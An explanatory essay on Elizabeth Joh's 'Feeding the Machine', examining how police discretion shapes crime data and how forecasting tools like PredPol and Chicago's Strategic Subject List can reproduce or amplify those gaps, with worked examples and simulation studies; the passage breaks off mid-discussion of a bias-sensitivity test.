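# Elizabeth Joh's "Feeding the Machine: Policing, Crime Data, and Algorithms"

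## What did Joh's essay argue, and what debate was it part of?

Predictive policing uses statistical analysis of past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. The term became common in the United States in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, paid seven agencies to develop forecasting models. In 2011 it backed trials in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), supporters hoped that an algorithm would find patterns human analysts might miss and assign officers more objectively than tradition or instinct.

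In *Feeding the Machine* (2017), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, explained why she doubted the claim to objectivity. She wrote the short essay for a *William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal* symposium on big data and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. Much of the legal writing in this area concerns what the police may do with large stores of data, but Joh was more interested in how the data came to exist. She wrote about policing and new technology again in *Artificial Intelligence and Policing* (2018), on the Supreme Court case of a robbery suspect whose own cellphone incriminated him.

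### The tools

Forecasting products are either place-based, ranking locations by expected crime, or person-based, scoring individuals by risk. Joh described examples of both.

The anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the computer scientist George Mohler created PredPol, the best known of the place-based products. It used the type, location and time of each past crime. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, a scholarly overview, traces the method to the "near repeat effect", the tendency of one crime to bring a spike of similar crimes nearby. The LAPD began using PredPol in 2011 to forecast property crimes such as car theft. Officers saw a map with 500-by-500-foot boxes marking where a crime was most likely during their shift.

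HunchLab, from the Philadelphia firm Azavea, used many more kinds of data. When the gunshot-detection company ShotSpotter (2018) bought the product, it said the inputs included historical crime data, season, time of day, day of the week, socioeconomic trends and upcoming events. HunchLab also suggested which patrol tactics officers should use once they arrived.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was a person-based program that scored people on their likelihood of becoming a "party to violence", meaning the victim or offender in a shooting. According to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, the formula used a person's age at their latest arrest, their number of weapons arrests, and how many times they had been the victim of a shooting, battery or assault. Early versions also counted gang affiliation and narcotics arrests, which the police later dropped.

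Police in Fresno, California, used Beware to make shorter-term forecasts. While officers were on their way to a call, the software searched public and commercial records about the people at the address and returned a color-coded threat level.

### The debate Joh entered

Joh found three criticisms of such algorithms in the existing debate. The first was that their aims are flawed or unclear. Chicago's list is an example, since a high score could mark a likely shooter or a likely victim, and the two call for very different responses from the police. The second was that the algorithms are secret. Vendors treat their formulas as property, so outsiders, and often the officers themselves, cannot check how a score was produced. The third was that the input data is poor, and that a forecast can be no better than the records behind it.

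Joh illustrated the debate with COMPAS, a tool that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and that some judges consult at sentencing. Its maker, Northpointe, did not disclose how the tool weighed its inputs. In 2016, reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did over the next two years. Among those with no new offense on record, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe disputed this reading, saying that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both findings can be true if the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. Both sides counted reoffending from arrest records, which the police produce.

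Joh objected that this debate treats the police as end users, when they also generate the data, in the form of records about other people. If a department were only a customer buying a forecasting product, the questions worth asking would be about the vendor's product, including its purpose, how it works, and what data went into it. But a patrol officer who reads a PredPol map may have written some of the reports behind it, whereas a judge who reads a COMPAS score is reasonably close to being an end user.

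### The argument, step by step

Joh's argument starts from the fact that forecasting programs learn from police records. PredPol's method called for past crimes, but it could use only those recorded in a department's files. Crime data, the official records of offenses, arrests and stops, cover only part of the crime that occurs.

Joh next argued that human choices filter what enters crime data. Victims decide whether to call the police, officers decide whom to stop and what to overlook, and departments decide which offenses and neighborhoods to prioritize. Much of this is police discretion, the freedom of officers and departments to choose which violations to pursue and how.

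Software that learns from selective records will reproduce the selection. Suppose a department spends a summer ticketing people who drink on one street corner but ignores the same behavior in a park across town. Its records will show drinking on the corner but not in the park, so any forecast based on them will rank the corner higher, however sophisticated the statistics.

Officers then follow the forecast back to the corner, where they find more drinking and write more tickets, which go into the data for the next forecast. This is a feedback loop, in which forecasts shape the records used to make later forecasts. The result seems to the department to confirm the forecast, because officers did find offenses at the predicted corner.

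Joh's final point is that the software makes police decisions harder to see. Before it arrived, a resident could ask a police commander why so many officers stood on a particular corner, and the commander would have had to defend the decision. Afterwards, the commander can point to a forecast. The original decision still influences the forecast, but it is buried in the data, where residents, courts and even the department's own leaders will have trouble finding it, let alone challenging it.

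Joh argues that ordinary police work distorts crime data, even when nobody would call that work misconduct. This goes further than the usual complaint about poor data, which suggests that better record-keeping would fix the problem. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, later examined the worse case, in which civil rights violations and manipulated statistics shape the records.

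The first two steps are hard to dispute. The others depend on which records a program uses and on what officers do with its output. Sean Malinowski of the LAPD, defending PredPol, explained that the department's forecasts left out arrests because residents had worried about a self-fulfilling prophecy. Leaving them out helps, since arrests reflect police choices more directly than a burglary victim's call does, but it does not remove the problem entirely. As *Five Ethical Challenges* points out, crime reports come from officers out looking for crime as well as from the public, and calls from the public have biases of their own. In New Delhi, where police map expected crime partly from emergency calls, wealthier and more socially empowered residents may account for a disproportionate share of the calls.

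The feedback loop depends on officers acting on the software's forecasts. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Police reported visiting 129 of 23,760 forecast locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidental because they had never used the software to direct patrols. The forecasts can therefore hardly have worsened any flaws in Plainfield's crime data. Joh's later steps describe a department that follows its software, and departments evidently varied a great deal in whether they did.

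The essay cannot settle how large the effect is, because Joh presented no new data. She also set aside whether a forecast can count toward reasonable suspicion, the legal standard an officer must meet before briefly stopping someone, although this was an obvious topic for a Fourth Amendment symposium. She proposed no remedy, and aimed only to change what lawyers and scholars look at when they assess these programs.

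### What became of the tools

Joh expected programs of this kind to become commonplace. The particular products she described mostly fared badly.

Chicago was the first to drop its predictive models. The police shut down the Strategic Subject List and its successor on November 1, 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants for them, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). In a summary of the advisory, *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models*, the office said development had taken ten years, and its concerns included unreliable scores and improperly trained officers.

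The LAPD dropped PredPol in April 2020. Chief Michel Moore attributed the decision to the COVID-19 budget crisis, while Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told BuzzFeed News that community organizing had forced it. Both explanations could be true. The department also had trouble showing that the program worked, since its inspector general had been unable to determine a year earlier whether it reduced crime.

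Santa Cruz, California, which had piloted predictive policing in 2011, became the first US city to ban it in June 2020. The ban changed little for the police, because a new chief, Andy Mills, had already suspended the practice in 2017. In the Los Angeles Times article *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020), Mills said the department had used the forecasts "to do purely enforcement" when it could have worked with residents on the underlying problems. PredPol supported the ordinance, which could still allow technology that does not perpetuate bias. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the company's product met that condition and that officers without such guidance rely on judgment that can also be biased. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Oakland voted unanimously in January 2021 to add a ban to an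 ordinance that already required the city council's permission for any new surveillance technology.

*Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists nine police departments that stopped using data-driven programs or lost the right to use them. Five of them had complained of weak results. Palo Alto's police said they "didn't get any value of it". The case closest to Joh's argument is Hagerstown, which canceled a $15,000-a-year service in 2018 after a study found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the predictions. The software had treated the station as the place where those crimes happened.

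PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and Wired reported in September 2023 that the company would shut down at the end of the year. The following week, The Markup published its check of 23,631 of the Plainfield forecasts. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported to police, a success rate under half a percent. The rate is low partly because the software issued about 80 forecasts a day in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes in one day, so most of them had to miss. A forecast that matched an unreported crime would also have counted as a miss.

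SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime prediction code. It had bought HunchLab from Azavea in 2018. Azavea had been uneasy for some time, and in *Why We Sold HunchLab* it objected to using predictive tools for pervasive surveillance and said that a product supporting such surveillance would not fit its mission.

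Joh was closer to right about the practice of data-driven policing than about the brands, which faded. *Five Ethical Challenges*, written after the Oakland ban, said that more departments were using data-driven methods than ever before. The LAPD made "enhancing data-driven policing" the first activity in its crime-reduction plan for 2019 to 2021, the same period in which it gave up PredPol.

The most ambitious program to come to light by 2025 was federal. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, described a network of license plate cameras reaching far into the country's interior. An algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Agents can then ask local police to find a reason for a stop, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener. One driver, Alek Schott, had made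 an overnight business trip from Houston to a town near the Mexican border. Sheriff's deputies held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Accounts of how often the method works differ widely. A former agent claimed an 85% success rate in finding contraband, while a former official in another sector knew of no successful interdictions based solely on plate patterns.

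In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units use financial activity for the same purpose. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reported that such units exist in the Spokane and Laredo sectors. Immigration and Customs Enforcement also has software that rates how likely a person is to be at a given address. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) cites an officer who testified that a raid had followed one of the software's leads. The officer did not know what data its recommendations were based on.

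These systems differ from the ones Joh wrote about, because travel and payment records are not crime data and exist whether or not an officer writes a report. Her argument still partly applies, because the Border Patrol chooses where many of the cameras stand and has set its own criteria for a suspicious trip, so its priorities shape what the algorithm can flag. The programs also raise the question she had set aside of whether a forecast can justify a stop. Courts have few chances to answer it when the official reason for the stop is a traffic violation. Schott has sued, and his case was pending in a federal court in Texas in late 2025.

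## How do police decisions shape crime data?

The idea that police help produce crime data is much older than forecasting software, and Joh took it from criminology. In 1970 the sociologist Donald Black argued that crime rates are social facts, produced mainly by the residents who complain and the officers who respond. A rate therefore deserves study as their product as well as a rough count of offenses. If recorded thefts in a town double, thefts may have increased, but residents may also have started calling the police more often, or officers may have begun writing up complaints they used to dismiss.

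In 1974 the political scientist Wesley Skogan described three steps between a crime and a statistic. Someone has to uncover the crime, an officer has to classify it as a particular offense, and the department has to record it. A stolen bicycle never appears in crime data if its owner doesn't tell the police, if the officer decides that the owner probably mislaid it, or if nobody files the report. The report can also list the wrong offense, and a PredPol forecast could then leave out the crime just as it would an unrecorded one.

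Joh's argument depends only on the claim that every crime figure mixes information about offenses with information about the people who noticed and recorded them. She thought it went too far to conclude from this that crime rates reveal only what the police do and don't measure crime at all. Police files do record real burglaries and robberies, and a large enough rise in either will usually show up there.

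### Who filters crime data

Most of the decisions Joh had in mind are routine. An officer who catches a teenager spray-painting a wall can make an arrest, call a parent or drive on. The choice depends partly on the teenager's manner and on what the person who complained wants. A shopkeeper who only wants the wall cleaned gives the officer little reason to start a case. An arrest can take hours to process, so an officer near the end of a shift may let a minor offense go, while one who wants overtime pay may look for an arrest. If the officer acts, someone has to write the report (in some departments AI now drafts it) and choose an offense category.

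Departments make similar choices on a larger scale. A chief who sets up a narcotics squad will get more drug arrests, and a department that spends little on investigating fraud will record little of it. Richardson and colleagues cited estimates that white-collar crime had affected about 25% of households and 49% of businesses, compared with about 7% prevalence for property crime and 1% for violent crime. These figures come from different studies and may not be strictly comparable, but fraud may be more common than those other crimes, and a police crime map would not show it. When departments stop sending officers to minor thefts, victims also have less reason to report them.

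Numerical targets can inflate or deflate crime data. Under a quota for arrests or tickets, officers write up behavior they would otherwise ignore. Pressure to show falling crime encourages downgrading, or recording an offense as less serious than it was. New York had both problems at once. More than a hundred retired police captains and higher-ranking officers told two criminologists that pressure for annual crime reductions had led some supervisors to manipulate statistics. According to Richardson and colleagues, some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, while some officers planted drugs or falsified records to meet their quotas.

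Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012. The mistake came to light only in 2015, after the department had begun using PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence on whether the faulty records went into the software. The records may have made no difference, because the LAPD was using the software to forecast property crimes.

Crimes can be missing from police data even when victims or witnesses report them. Joh cites British inspectors who found in 2014 that police had failed to record about one in five crimes reported to them.

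Police decisions often do not shape crime data. Reported crime, meaning offenses that police learn about from victims or witnesses, depends on decisions that the police do not directly control. Joh gave the example of Walmart, which is large enough to raise or lower a town's theft figures by changing its rules on which shoplifters to hand over to the police, even if the amount of shoplifting stays the same. She also noted that Latino residents reported fewer crimes in 2017 amid fears about immigration enforcement.

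Police conduct can still influence whether people report crimes. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the sheriff's office unlawfully stopped and arrested Latino residents. The US Justice Department concluded in 2011 that the office had created a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to report crimes.

### How much crime victims report

The best estimates of the reporting rate, the share of offenses that victims or witnesses report to the police, come from the National Crime Victimization Survey. Federal interviewers ask a large sample of Americans about crimes they have suffered, including those not reported to the police. People who did not report a crime give reasons such as fear of reprisal, a belief that the police would not help, or the triviality of the matter. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates the 2024 reporting rate at 48% for violent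 crime and 30% for property crime, with wide variation among particular crimes.

| Crime | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other household theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

The changes for robbery and for rape and sexual assault are statistically significant, but victims' behavior is unlikely to have changed so much in a year. In 2024, half the survey's sample answered a redesigned questionnaire. The table's figures for that year come from the other half, about 109,000 people, very few of whom had been robbed or raped. The rates for burglary and car theft changed much less and are probably safer to use.

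The redesigned questionnaire also recorded more crime. Its 2024 rate for simple assault was 18.8 per 1,000 people, compared with 14.4 from the old questionnaire, according to Truman and Tapp (2026) in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. The crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) noted in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the gap was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. If the police never learned of most of the extra crimes, the true reporting rates are lower than those in the table. The preliminary 2025 results include no reporting rates, and the final results are not due until 2027.

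Even a perfect victim survey would miss much of what Joh wrote about. It covers people and households, so it leaves out shoplifting and other crimes against businesses. It also cannot measure drug possession or public drinking, because there is no victim to interview. Police records of such offenses consist largely of those that officers find themselves, for example on patrol or during a stop, and nobody knows what share of all such offenses they find.

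Joh's premise that police decisions shape crime data is weaker for bank robbery than for most crimes. The staff call the police at once, the bank has to account for the money, and an officer is unlikely to talk the manager out of making a report. Nearly every bank robbery is therefore recorded, and a map of the recorded ones shows fairly well where they happen. Car theft is also recorded more fully than most crimes, perhaps because owners need a police report to claim on their insurance. So the premise is weaker for the car-theft forecasts that the LAPD bought from PredPol than it would be for a forecast of drug dealing. Burglary falls somewhere between car theft and drug dealing, since well over half of burglaries are never reported to the police.

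In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, Brantingham pointed out that white victims left more crimes unreported than Black or Latino victims did, according to federal survey figures for 2006 to 2010. This also contradicts the common argument that Black and Latino residents report less crime because they distrust the police. Richardson and colleagues, however, cited research suggesting that groups with a less favorable view of the local police are less likely to report crimes they witness. Both findings could be right, because people who distrust the police may still need their help as victims but can choose not to get involved as witnesses.

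The mix of crimes may explain part of the pattern, because people report rape, robbery and aggravated assault more often than simple assault. In the 2024 survey, those three crimes made up about 48% of violent crimes against Black victims and 39% of those against white victims. A national average can also miss a sharp local fall in reporting, like the one among Latino residents in 2017. Still, we can't assume that calls to the police undercount crime more in Black neighborhoods than in white ones.

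### How bias removes and adds records

Brantingham, who had a stake in the answer because his company sold place-based forecasts, asked how bias among officers would affect crime data. He began by identifying four ways the police learn of a crime. For a burglary, a resident may call, an officer on patrol may notice a forced door, an officer may catch the burglar in the act, or another event, such as a traffic stop that turns up stolen goods, may lead the police back to the burglary.

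An officer's bias against a victim's group can keep a burglary out of the data. When the officer responds to a call or finds a forced door, that bias tends to make the crime seem less important. The officer may record the burglary as vandalism or trespassing, or discourage the victim from filing a report. An officer who sees a broken window may also drive past because of who seems to live there.

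When an officer catches someone in the act or searches a car, bias against the suspect has the opposite effect and adds records. The officer is more likely to step in, make an arrest and choose a serious charge, so a trespass may be recorded as a burglary. A department that assigns officers based on its records will then send too few to places where bias has been mainly against victims, and too many to places where it has been mainly against suspects. Brantingham cited earlier work arguing that minority communities suffer from both problems, with too little policing of serious crimes such as homicide and too much of minor ones.

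He suspected that lost records are much more common than added ones, because the police depend on the public to tell them about most crimes. That is plausible for burglary and theft, but it does not hold for drug offenses, which he agreed the police discover mainly through their own work. He also admitted that precise figures were hard to find. He then simulated how lost and added records affect a forecasting algorithm.

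Racial bias is one of several factors that affect which crimes enter police records, and large gaps in recorded crime between districts can appear without it. For reported crime, the number of records is the number of offenses multiplied by the reporting rate and by the share of reports that the police record. Two districts, A and B, could therefore each have 100 burglaries in a year but different numbers of records, if their reporting or recording rates differ.

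- In A, victims report 60% of burglaries and the police record 90% of the reports, so 100 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 records.
- In B, victims report 40% and the police record 70% of the reports, so 100 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 records.

A appears to have almost twice as much burglary as B, although both have the same amount. The gap is larger than either filter would produce alone because their effects multiply. Better record-keeping would close only part of it. If the police in B recorded 90% of reports, as they do in A, B would have 36 records, still well below A's 54. A department that divided its burglary patrols according to these records would give B's residents too little protection.

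The same district can look worse than it is for crimes that police discover themselves. If 100 people in each district are carrying illegal drugs, and officers search 5 of them in A and 20 in B and record everything they find, B will have four times as many drug offenses on file as A. B will still have about half as many burglaries on file, so which district looks more dangerous depends on which crimes the department chooses to forecast.

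### Unlawful policing and "dirty data"

Richardson and colleagues studied police misconduct, a more serious problem than the ordinary discretion that concerned Joh. They found thirteen places, including Chicago, New York, Baltimore and New Orleans, that had developed or used predictive policing and where government investigations, court-monitored settlements or similar agreements had documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal police practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct had been available to the forecasting systems. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

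They called such records "dirty data". The term covers deliberately altered statistics and arrests based on planted evidence, but also false reports from the public and records distorted by personal or social bias.

Chicago is the main case. In 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois reported that many of the street stops Chicago police made in 2012 and 2013 were unlawful, and that police disproportionately targeted Black residents. A later Justice Department investigation found that officers had a pattern of using unconstitutional force and that video or other evidence contradicted some of their reports. During the same years, the city built and ran the Strategic Subject List, which counted arrests even if they did not lead to a conviction. By 2017 the list covered 398,684 people, and 56% of the city's Black men under thirty had a score.

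The study cites an analysis in which more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime. This figure needs caution because it is hard to reconcile with a formula that used a person's age at their latest arrest, or with a Chicago Sun-Times report that the list included people arrested and fingerprinted since 2013.

The evidence linking misconduct to forecasts is weaker elsewhere. New Orleans gave the data-mining company Palantir police records that included calls for service and officers' notes on street encounters. Palantir's system identified mostly young Black men as likely to be involved in violence, and the police had disproportionately targeted the same group. Richardson and colleagues acknowledged that this match could have other explanations. They found no evidence that the Maricopa County sheriff's office ran a forecasting system. Some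 nearby cities had used such software and had access to the sheriff's data, but nobody could confirm that the software had used that data.

These gaps come largely from secrecy about what data the software used. But even with more openness, the method could show only that tainted records were available to a system, or even that the system used them, and not how much they changed any forecast. It also depends on an official investigation, so it cannot detect the kind of distortion that interested Joh, which comes from officers using their ordinary judgment, such as at the end of a shift. Courts will not forbid that, though they can order a department to stop making unlawful searches. Even then, the old records will remain in the department's files.

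Richardson and colleagues doubted that anyone could clean such data, because several kinds of manipulation may affect the same records and leave nothing reliable to check them against. Brantingham thought researchers should learn to detect and correct the biases instead of discarding the data. Correcting them would require a good estimate of what is missing. To get from B's 28 recorded burglaries to the real 100, an analyst would need to know both B's reporting rate and the share of reports its police record. A national survey cannot provide either figure for one district, let alone for a 500-foot box on a patrol map.

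## How do gaps in crime data change an algorithm's predictions?

Suppose a forecasting program receives the 54 burglary records from district A and the 28 from district B. The records don't show that the two districts had equal numbers of burglaries, so the program will rank A higher. Joh's feedback loop would then worsen the imbalance. Showing that gaps in crime data persist in forecasts is much easier than showing that they grow.

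### The Oakland simulation

Joh's main evidence was a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac. Forecasts are hard to test for bias because nobody has a complete list of crimes to compare them with. Lum and Isaac addressed this problem by choosing drug crime, since health surveys ask about drug use whether or not the police know of it.

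Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, combined a computer-generated population that matched Oakland's demographics with answers to a national survey on drug use to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid over the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, so the number of users mostly followed population density. In police records, however, drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely nonwhite and low-income areas, where they were about 200 times as common as elsewhere.

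Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police's drug records to produce a forecast for every day of 2011. The company had published the method, which it adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in a square at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over its past crimes, each at a time tᵢ. Each crime temporarily raises the predicted rate. The parameter θ is the predicted number of further crimes that follow it, and ω sets how quickly the increase fades. The police patrol the squares with the highest predicted rates. The formula doesn't include race. It also doesn't include the chance that a crime gets recorded, so the model treats a square where few crimes are recorded as one where few occur.

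The algorithm mostly picked the neighborhoods that already appeared most often in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups.

Lum and Isaac's original run assumed that extra patrols would not change how much crime the police found. In another run, they added 20% to the crimes observed in each targeted square and included the added crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecast rates in targeted squares and those elsewhere then kept widening compared with the original run.

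One objection is that people do not always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. Drug dealing may well concentrate on particular streets, so the true pattern was probably less even than the estimates. But the estimates would have to be very wrong to explain a difference of 200 to 1.

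The Oakland study is therefore good evidence that gaps persist. It is weaker evidence that they grow, because Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure themselves. They showed that the gaps would grow if patrols found more crime, but not by how much in a real city.

### When a gap grows

District A has 54 of the 82 burglary records, or about 66%. If the program uses only reported crime, and residents and police behave the same way next year, there will again be 54 records in A and 28 elsewhere, so rerunning the forecast won't change A's share.

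Suppose the program also counts discovered crime, meaning offenses that police find on their own, such as possession of stolen goods. These offenses are equally common in both districts, and patrols find a total of 60 a year. Their effect on the records depends on where the department sends its patrols.

| Patrols | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered crime not counted | 54 | 28 | 66% |
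| Split evenly | 84 | 58 | 59% |
| Split in proportion to records | 94 | 48 | 66% |
| All sent to A | 114 | 28 | 80% |

If the department divides its patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the gap stays the same, because the new records split the same way as the old ones. The gap widens only if A gets a larger share of the patrols than its share of the records. Forecasting software encourages this, since a PredPol map marks only a few boxes in the city. Even then, A's share of each year's records stops rising at 80%, because people in B keep reporting burglaries.

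### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled the feedback loop between patrols and crime records mathematically. In their simplest model, one officer covers two areas, north and south. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in the north and a black ball for each one recorded in the south. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same color. The area with more records is more likely to be patrolled, and only the patrolled area can gain a record that day. Ideally, each area's share of the patrols would eventually match its share of the crime.

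Suppose first that a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either area. The patrols should then split evenly, but the urn doesn't tend toward an even split. The share of red balls settles at a random value whose probability distribution depends only on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start. If it began with 54 red and 28 black balls, the final share of red would average 66%, and about 95% of runs would end between 55% and 76%. So with equal crime rates, the original gap persists on average, though it may grow or shrink by chance.

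The result changes if the crime rates differ even slightly. Let a patrol have a 10% chance of finding a crime in the north and an 11% chance in the south. The south should get 11/21 of the patrols, or about 52%. If s is the south's current share of the balls, the chance that the next ball added is black is

0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

From an even start, this gives 52%, which is correct. But once the urn is 52% black, the officer goes south more often, and the chance rises to about 55%. The south's higher crime rate now counts twice, because it affects both where the officer looks and what the officer finds. The chance is always greater than s, so the drift continues until the south gets nearly every patrol.

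That can take an extremely long time. With crime rates this close, the north's records would have to multiply about a thousandfold before the south had even two-thirds of the total. The drift is faster when the rates differ more or when old records expire, as they do in PredPol's method.

Ensign and colleagues tried the model on the Oakland data, using the two regions with the most drug records. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the top region. When each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the simulated urn moved toward sending all patrols to that region over 1,000 days. The error was smaller when residents' reports counted as much as police discoveries. Putting the Oakland rates into their formula gives the top region about 60% of patrols in the long run, about three percentage points too many.

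This problem is much milder than the word "runaway" suggests, but PredPol's own algorithm behaved less predictably than the urn model. Its forecasts varied widely between simulated years, and Ensign and colleagues judged it still prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

One correction is to discard some discovered crimes before they reach the algorithm. If the program sends the officer north 90% of the time, the department drops 90% of the crimes discovered in the north and 10% of those discovered in the south. With equal crime rates, 90 discoveries in the north and 10 in the south would each be cut to 9. Crimes reported by residents stay in the data. In simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm close to each area's true share of crime, though PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

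To use the correction, a department must know how it learned of each crime. This would have been difficult in Plainfield, New Jersey, where crime reports did not show whether an incident came from an officer on patrol or from the public, according to The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023). The correction also would not help with the burglaries in A and B, since the 54 and 28 records all come from residents' reports. Ensign and colleagues assumed that reports track the true crime rate and acknowledged that their solution might fail if they did not.

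There is little evidence on whether the feedback loop has operated in real departments. The Markup (2021) analyzed more than 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 US cities and counties. The most heavily targeted areas tended to have larger shares of Black and Latino residents than their jurisdictions as a whole. Either gaps in crime data or real differences in crime could produce that pattern, and the forecasts alone are not enough to distinguish between them. In arrest records from eleven departments, the arrest rate in forecast areas was about the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. This is evidence against a strong loop that works through arrests. But nearly every department refused to release data on how officers responded to the forecasts, and some officers may have ignored them.

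### PredPol's reply

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying it did not forecast drug crime. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes PredPol's chief executive, MacDonald, explaining that drug laws "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers." The company also said it used no arrest data. In a later blog post, PredPol (2019) wrote that its information about each incident came directly from victims.

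PredPol's earlier sales pitch had been less careful. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offenses the company could predict for the San Francisco police.

Still, the reply weakens the claim that gaps grow, because patrols cannot add their own discoveries to a program's data if it uses only what victims report. SoundThinking, which took over PredPol's customers, relies on a similar defense. Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked for the company, wrote in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* that its software uses data on serious crimes, mostly reported by victims and other citizens. They added that Ensign and colleagues designed their correction for systems trained on arrests.

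The reply is much weaker against the claim that gaps persist. Lum had already argued that victims' reports would have the same flaw as arrests if people in some neighborhoods reported a larger share of crimes than people in others. Her simulation could not show how much this mattered because it used drug crime.

### A simulation with victim reports only

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied this problem using data from Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce had surveyed about 10,000 residents and published results for each of the city's 19 urban districts. Across districts, the share of residents who had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 ranged from 5% to 18%, and the rate at which victims reported crimes ranged from 13% to 33%. Few cities publish such figures by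 district.

Akpinar and colleagues used these rates to simulate six years of crime, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained one copy of a PredPol-like algorithm on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. Each day, the algorithm chose 50 one-kilometer grid squares as hot spots to patrol. The simulation left out crimes discovered by police and any effect of patrols on crime, so it had no feedback loop.

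The copy trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots, but the copy trained on reported crimes did not. Usaquén, where victims reported only 13% of crimes, received on average 20.4% of its true number of hot spots. Kennedy, with a reporting rate of 28%, received 126.1%. Usaquén also had the highest victimization rate in the city, yet the algorithm sent too few patrols there.

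Usaquén lost about four-fifths of its hot spots, even though its reporting rate was a little over half the average for all districts. A list of fixed length can exaggerate such differences, because a square that falls just short of the top 50 is left off. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy to make the list. A simpler algorithm based on moving averages produced similar errors, so the problem did not come from PredPol's particular formula.

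The errors did not consistently favor rich or poor districts. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while Kennedy is largely working class. The pattern could differ in other cities. The survey recorded where victims lived, but the simulation used the survey's figures as reporting rates for the places where crimes happened.

Since Akpinar and colleagues knew the reporting rates, they tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each square's predicted crime by its district's rate. In Usaquén this meant multiplying by about 7.7. The corrected forecasts gave districts closer to the right number of hot spots, but often placed them in the wrong squares within each district.

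Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have 10 crimes, but by chance victims report none in one square and three in the other. Multiplying these counts by 7.7 to correct for underreporting gives 0 and 23, so one square seems free of crime and the other seems to have more than twice its true amount. A full correction would require surveying each of hundreds of small areas separately.

### Can a bias be too small to matter?

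Brantingham, the PredPol co-founder, tested how much bias the data could contain before the algorithm's results changed. He simulated 620 crimes at a single location, using known values for the background rate and the other parts of PredPol's formula. He then deleted between 2% and 20% of the crimes at random, as if officers had downgraded them, and had the algorithm estimate the values again. In separate runs he added crimes, as if officers had upgraded lesser offenses.

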